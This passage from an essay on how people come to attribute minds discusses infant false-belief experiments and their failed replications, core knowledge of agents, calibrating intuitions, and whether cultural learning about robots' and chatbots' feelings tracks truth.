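Heyes answers that much learning from others requires no understanding of what they intend. Animals learn from one another when none of them is trying to teach, and she thinks children could learn even some language this way before they can read minds. She calls her account "a bootstrapping story" and admits that bootstrapping can look a lot like circularity.

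Gaze following gives some idea of how the process could start. Newborns look longer at a triangle of dark blobs resembling a face than at the same triangle upside down. On Heyes's account, babies who start with this preference can pick up gaze following through ordinary learning from rewards, if eye contact tends to bring smiles and attention and looking where someone else looks tends to reveal something interesting. Nagai's robot learned to follow gaze from similar feedback. A baby who has learned to follow her mother's gaze in this way will see what her mother is naming, and can begin to link words to things.

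It is harder to see how rewards alone could produce the concept of a false belief, so Sperber's challenge still needs an answer. But the circularity argument works only if all cultural learning requires mindreading, and some apparently doesn't.

### Testing infants for beliefs about beliefs

Strickland and Jacob relied heavily on experiments in which infants seemed to expect people to act on false beliefs. Heyes accepts that if infants do this using the same mechanisms as adults, mindreading can't come from conversation, because infants can't yet converse. So it matters a great deal whether the results of those experiments can be replicated.

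Many false-belief tests for young children depend on where they look. A person on a screen forms a false belief about where something is, and researchers record whether the child looks in advance at the place where that person would mistakenly search. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* reports that 160 children aged 25 months showed no sign of this. However, the children did not reliably anticipate the person's actions at all, so the result casts doubt on the test at least as much as on the claim that children this young understand false beliefs.

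In *Evidence for goal- and mixed evidence for false belief-based action prediction* (2022), Kaltefleiter, Schuwerk and colleagues followed a large group of children from age two to four. The children looked to the correct place more often than chance in one false-belief condition and less often than chance in the other. Children following a simpler rule, such as looking at the last place the object had been, could produce that pattern without thinking about anyone's beliefs.

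A much larger project then tested a more basic distinction, between knowing and not knowing. In *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025) showed scenes of hide-and-seek to 703 adults and 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months. Adults looked ahead to the hiding place when the seeker knew where to go, but had no preference when the seeker didn't. Zimmer, who worked on the project, reports in her 2025 doctoral thesis that toddlers looked to the same place in both cases, and more strongly when the seeker did not know.

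Zimmer suspects a problem with the videos, which may have demanded too much of toddlers or differed in their timing, because other studies have found that children this young notice what people do and don't know. If she is wrong, the claim that infants understand false beliefs would be hard to defend, since noticing that someone doesn't know something should be easier than working out what they wrongly believe. The evidence for very early mindreading is weaker than it seemed in 2015, but failing to find an ability with a difficult task doesn't prove that children lack it.

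### Core knowledge of agents

The toddlers in Schuwerk's project did predict what someone would do from that person's goal. Spelke and Kinzler (2007), in *Core knowledge*, attribute this kind of ability to infants. They argue that people are born with a few separate systems for representing the world, including one for agents. This system represents agents as pursuing goals by efficient means and as responding to others. When agents have faces, it also uses the direction of their gaze. Chicks and monkeys are also sensitive to what a predator or competitor can see, which suggests that the system is very old.

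In one experiment, three-month-olds watched someone reach over a barrier for an object, which lit up when the person touched it. Once the barrier was gone, the infants looked longer when the hand still reached the roundabout way than when it went straight to the object, as though they had expected the person to save effort. In *Precis of What Babies Know*, Spelke (2023) cites this and other results as evidence that core systems work automatically, stay the same throughout life and are unaffected by what people explicitly believe.

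This is close to the fixed-tracker hypothesis, but it is about goals rather than false beliefs, so the failed replications don't refute it. It would explain why someone who is sure that a robot vacuum cleaner has no mind might still see it as trying to get under the sofa. Freire and colleagues similarly suggest that people who know a chatbot is a computer may still respond to it as if it had a human mind.

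But the core system leaves a lot for infants to learn. Spelke reports that newborns are as interested in the movements of a hen as in those of a human, and attend equally to the direct gaze of a person, a monkey and a sheep. Three-month-olds don't yet expect people to reach for objects rather than places. Infants apparently start with a general idea of an agent and have to learn which things around them are agents and what those agents tend to want.

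### How an evolved capacity can need learning

Faces show how evolution and learning can work together. The newborn's preference for three blobs in a triangle seems to be innate. By three months, infants prefer human faces to those of other primates, and their preferences also depend on whom they have seen. In a study that Spelke and Kinzler describe, white Israeli infants preferred to look at white faces, and infants in Ethiopia preferred black faces. Infants from African families growing up in Israel, mostly among white people, had no consistent preference.

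Infants evolved to attend to faces, and they learn what their own families look like by seeing them. A capacity to attribute minds could develop in the same way. Infants might be born attending to self-propelled movement, gaze and timely replies, and learn from experience which of the things that show these signs are worth treating as agents. For nearly all of human history, those were people and animals. Smart speakers are too recent for evolution to have shaped whether people treat them as agents too.

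In his reply to Strickland and Jacob, Frith distinguishes fast, implicit mindreading, which predicts what someone will do next, from explicit mindreading, which people use to explain and justify actions. He cites studies in which Japanese children passed verbal false-belief tasks later than Western children. When asked why a character had looked in the wrong place for his chocolate, the Japanese children talked about where the chocolate was or what he had promised to do, rather than what he thought. They were not delayed when they could point to show where someone would go. Culture seems to have affected how the children explained behaviour more than how they predicted it.

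*Explaining Human Mind-Reading* offers a further reason for a mixed account. It points out that if evolution alone had shaped mindreading to deal with social life, it would be hard to explain why mindreading varies between cultures and is not more accurate. But cultural learning alone would not easily explain why people in different places do it so similarly and so well.

Step 3 therefore needs rewording. People learn much of how to use the capacity to attribute minds, including which kinds of thing have minds and how to talk about them, though they probably don't learn the whole capacity. The argument can still proceed to step 4, which requires only that some part of the capacity be open to change.

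### Checking a judgment against the facts

People can learn falsehoods from experience and from others as easily as they learn truths. A child might learn from her grandmother, for example, that thunder turns milk sour. So step 4 does not follow from step 3 without some reason to think that learning about machines' minds leads people towards the truth.

Philosophers have asked whether we can check intuitions against something we know independently, as a cook can check her kitchen scales with a one-kilogram bag of sugar. Irikefe's *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions* describes the worry that because nobody can calibrate intuitions about philosophical cases, nobody can rule out that they reflect quirks of our own minds. Robert Cummins, one of the critics it discusses, argued that if we have an independent way to find the answer, we don't need the intuition, and if we have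 none, we can't tell whether the intuition is any good.

Cummins was writing about philosophers, but the dilemma also applies to judgments about robots' feelings. When a child says that Robovie was scared and an adult says that it wasn't, we have no independent way to check who is right.

Reflective equilibrium is a possible alternative to such a test. A person adjusts her general principles to fit her judgments about cases, and her judgments to fit her principles. Cummins (1998), in *Reflections on reflective equilibrium*, calls this a familiar scientific method under a new name. Scientists also build a theory to account for their observations and dismiss some awkward observations as noise. But he notes that whether a dismissal counts as reasonable depends partly on the theory they already hold.

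An adult who believes that only living things feel will put a child's answer about Robovie down to immaturity, while a child who believes that anything able to say it is scared can be scared will think the adult is being unkind. Both views can be internally consistent, but they contradict each other, so at least one is wrong.

The demand for calibration is reasonable, even though we attribute pain to other people without direct access to their feelings. When someone breaks an arm, we have several partly separate checks on our judgment that they are in pain. We have bodies like theirs, we know what such an injury does to us, and we can see them protect the arm when they think they are alone. Few of these checks apply to a machine, especially one designed to look or sound as if it had feelings.

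### When practice makes people accurate

Practice improves only some intuitions. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about how far to trust experts, describe two conditions for this improvement. The environment must contain reliable cues, and people must be able to learn them through long practice with prompt and clear feedback. Chess players meet both conditions. People who pick shares or forecast distant political events generally don't, and may become more confident without becoming more accurate.

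People who use machines can often test their judgments about what a machine can do. Someone who expects a smart speaker to remember her favourite song will find out within seconds whether it does. If she owns several devices, she can learn which ones store information and how to tell.

Judgments about whether a machine can feel are different, because people don't find out whether they were right. A child who apologises to a robot, for example, never learns whether the apology was necessary. What a robot like Robovie says doesn't settle the question, because researchers chose its words.

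Other people's reactions are the one kind of feedback about feelings that is quick and clear. A seven-year-old who says the vacuum cleaner is sad may get a smile from her aunt and a laugh from her older brother. With enough practice, she will become very good at predicting whether the people around her think vacuum cleaners have feelings.

### Correcting children or passing on a convention

Adults teach children facts, such as that whales aren't fish, and conventions, such as putting forks on the left. Either way, the children end up agreeing with the adults. So when American children come to agree with American adults that robots don't feel, their agreement doesn't show whether they have corrected a mistake or adopted a convention.

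Adults' greater age and knowledge are not much reason to prefer their judgments about what has a mind. Mead reported that adults on Manus blamed spirits where children looked for physical causes. Growing up there meant seeing more minds in the world, while growing up in the United States seems to mean seeing fewer in robots. Trusting American adults simply because they are adults would therefore mean trusting the adults of Manus too.

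A belief's popularity doesn't show that it is true, either. Freire and colleagues report Pascal Boyer's argument that ideas attributing humanlike minds to things spread because they are easy to remember and pass on, which would make them popular whether or not they were true. The same may apply to a short rule such as "machines don't have feelings", which is easier to remember than an account of what a feeling requires.

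We could look for signs of a convention by varying the robot that people are asked about. People who are responding to evidence should change their answers when the robot's abilities or inner workings change in ways they consider relevant, whereas people who are following a rule about machines will give the same answer every time. An experimenter could ask adults what, if anything, a robot would have to be like for them to say it could feel pain, and then describe one like that. Adults who still said no, and couldn't say why, would probably be following a rule. Children would then have less reason to defer to that rule, though it could still be true.

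### What disagreement between cultures implies

Suppose two groups judge whether each of 100 machines has a mind, and they disagree about 40 of them. One group must be wrong about each of those 40, so at least one group has made 20 or more mistakes. Disagreement can therefore show that at least one group is unreliable even when nobody knows the right answers. It doesn't show which group, because the mistakes might be evenly divided or one group might have made all of them.

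This reasoning works only if both groups understand the question the same way, which is doubtful when one answers about *kokoro* and the other about the mind. It also applies less clearly to differences of degree, as in Castelo and Sarvary's survey, where both groups leaned towards saying that robots aren't conscious. Two weather forecasters with different information, for example, can give different chances of rain and both have good records.

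An American who is sure that robots aren't conscious might be less sure if she had grown up in Osaka. That alone needn't make her doubt her view. If she had grown up in the fourteenth century, she would have thought that the sun went round the earth, but astronomers now have evidence that people then lacked. Japanese and American adults, however, can buy the same robots and read the same manuals, and it is hard to name any evidence about robots' consciousness that only one group has. If the difference comes from upbringing rather than evidence, both groups have reason to be less certain.

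Agreement supports a belief only when people reached it more or less independently. Adults in all 33 communities that Neldner and colleagues visited tended to say that animals have feelings, and many of those communities have their own long experience with animals. If researchers someday find similar agreement about robots, it will be better support for the belief if it comes from living with robots than from watching the same films.

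### What learning how a device works can correct

Teaching can still make people more accurate. Many mistakes about machines are mistakes about how they work, and an explanation can correct these. Someone could tell the young children in Dietz's study that connected speakers share what they hear. If the children who met Robovie had seen its hidden operators, they would have learned that people were controlling it, and might have considered that possibility with the next robot.

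Such knowledge can also improve judgments about feelings, in a limited way. A cue is evidence of a feeling only if it is more likely to occur when the feeling is there than when it isn't. The researchers had planned for Robovie to say it was scared, and it would have said so whether or not it felt anything. A child who discovers this should stop counting the sentence as evidence of fear. She can do this without knowing whether Robovie has feelings, just as someone can disregard a thermometer with a painted-on needle without knowing the temperature.

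This adjusts how much weight to give a cue, and a teacher could explain it without telling children what to conclude. It is harder to apply to a chatbot that composes its own replies. Nobody wrote its sentences in advance, but it learned from vast amounts of text in which people describe their fears, so there is some reason to expect it to describe fears whether or not it feels any.
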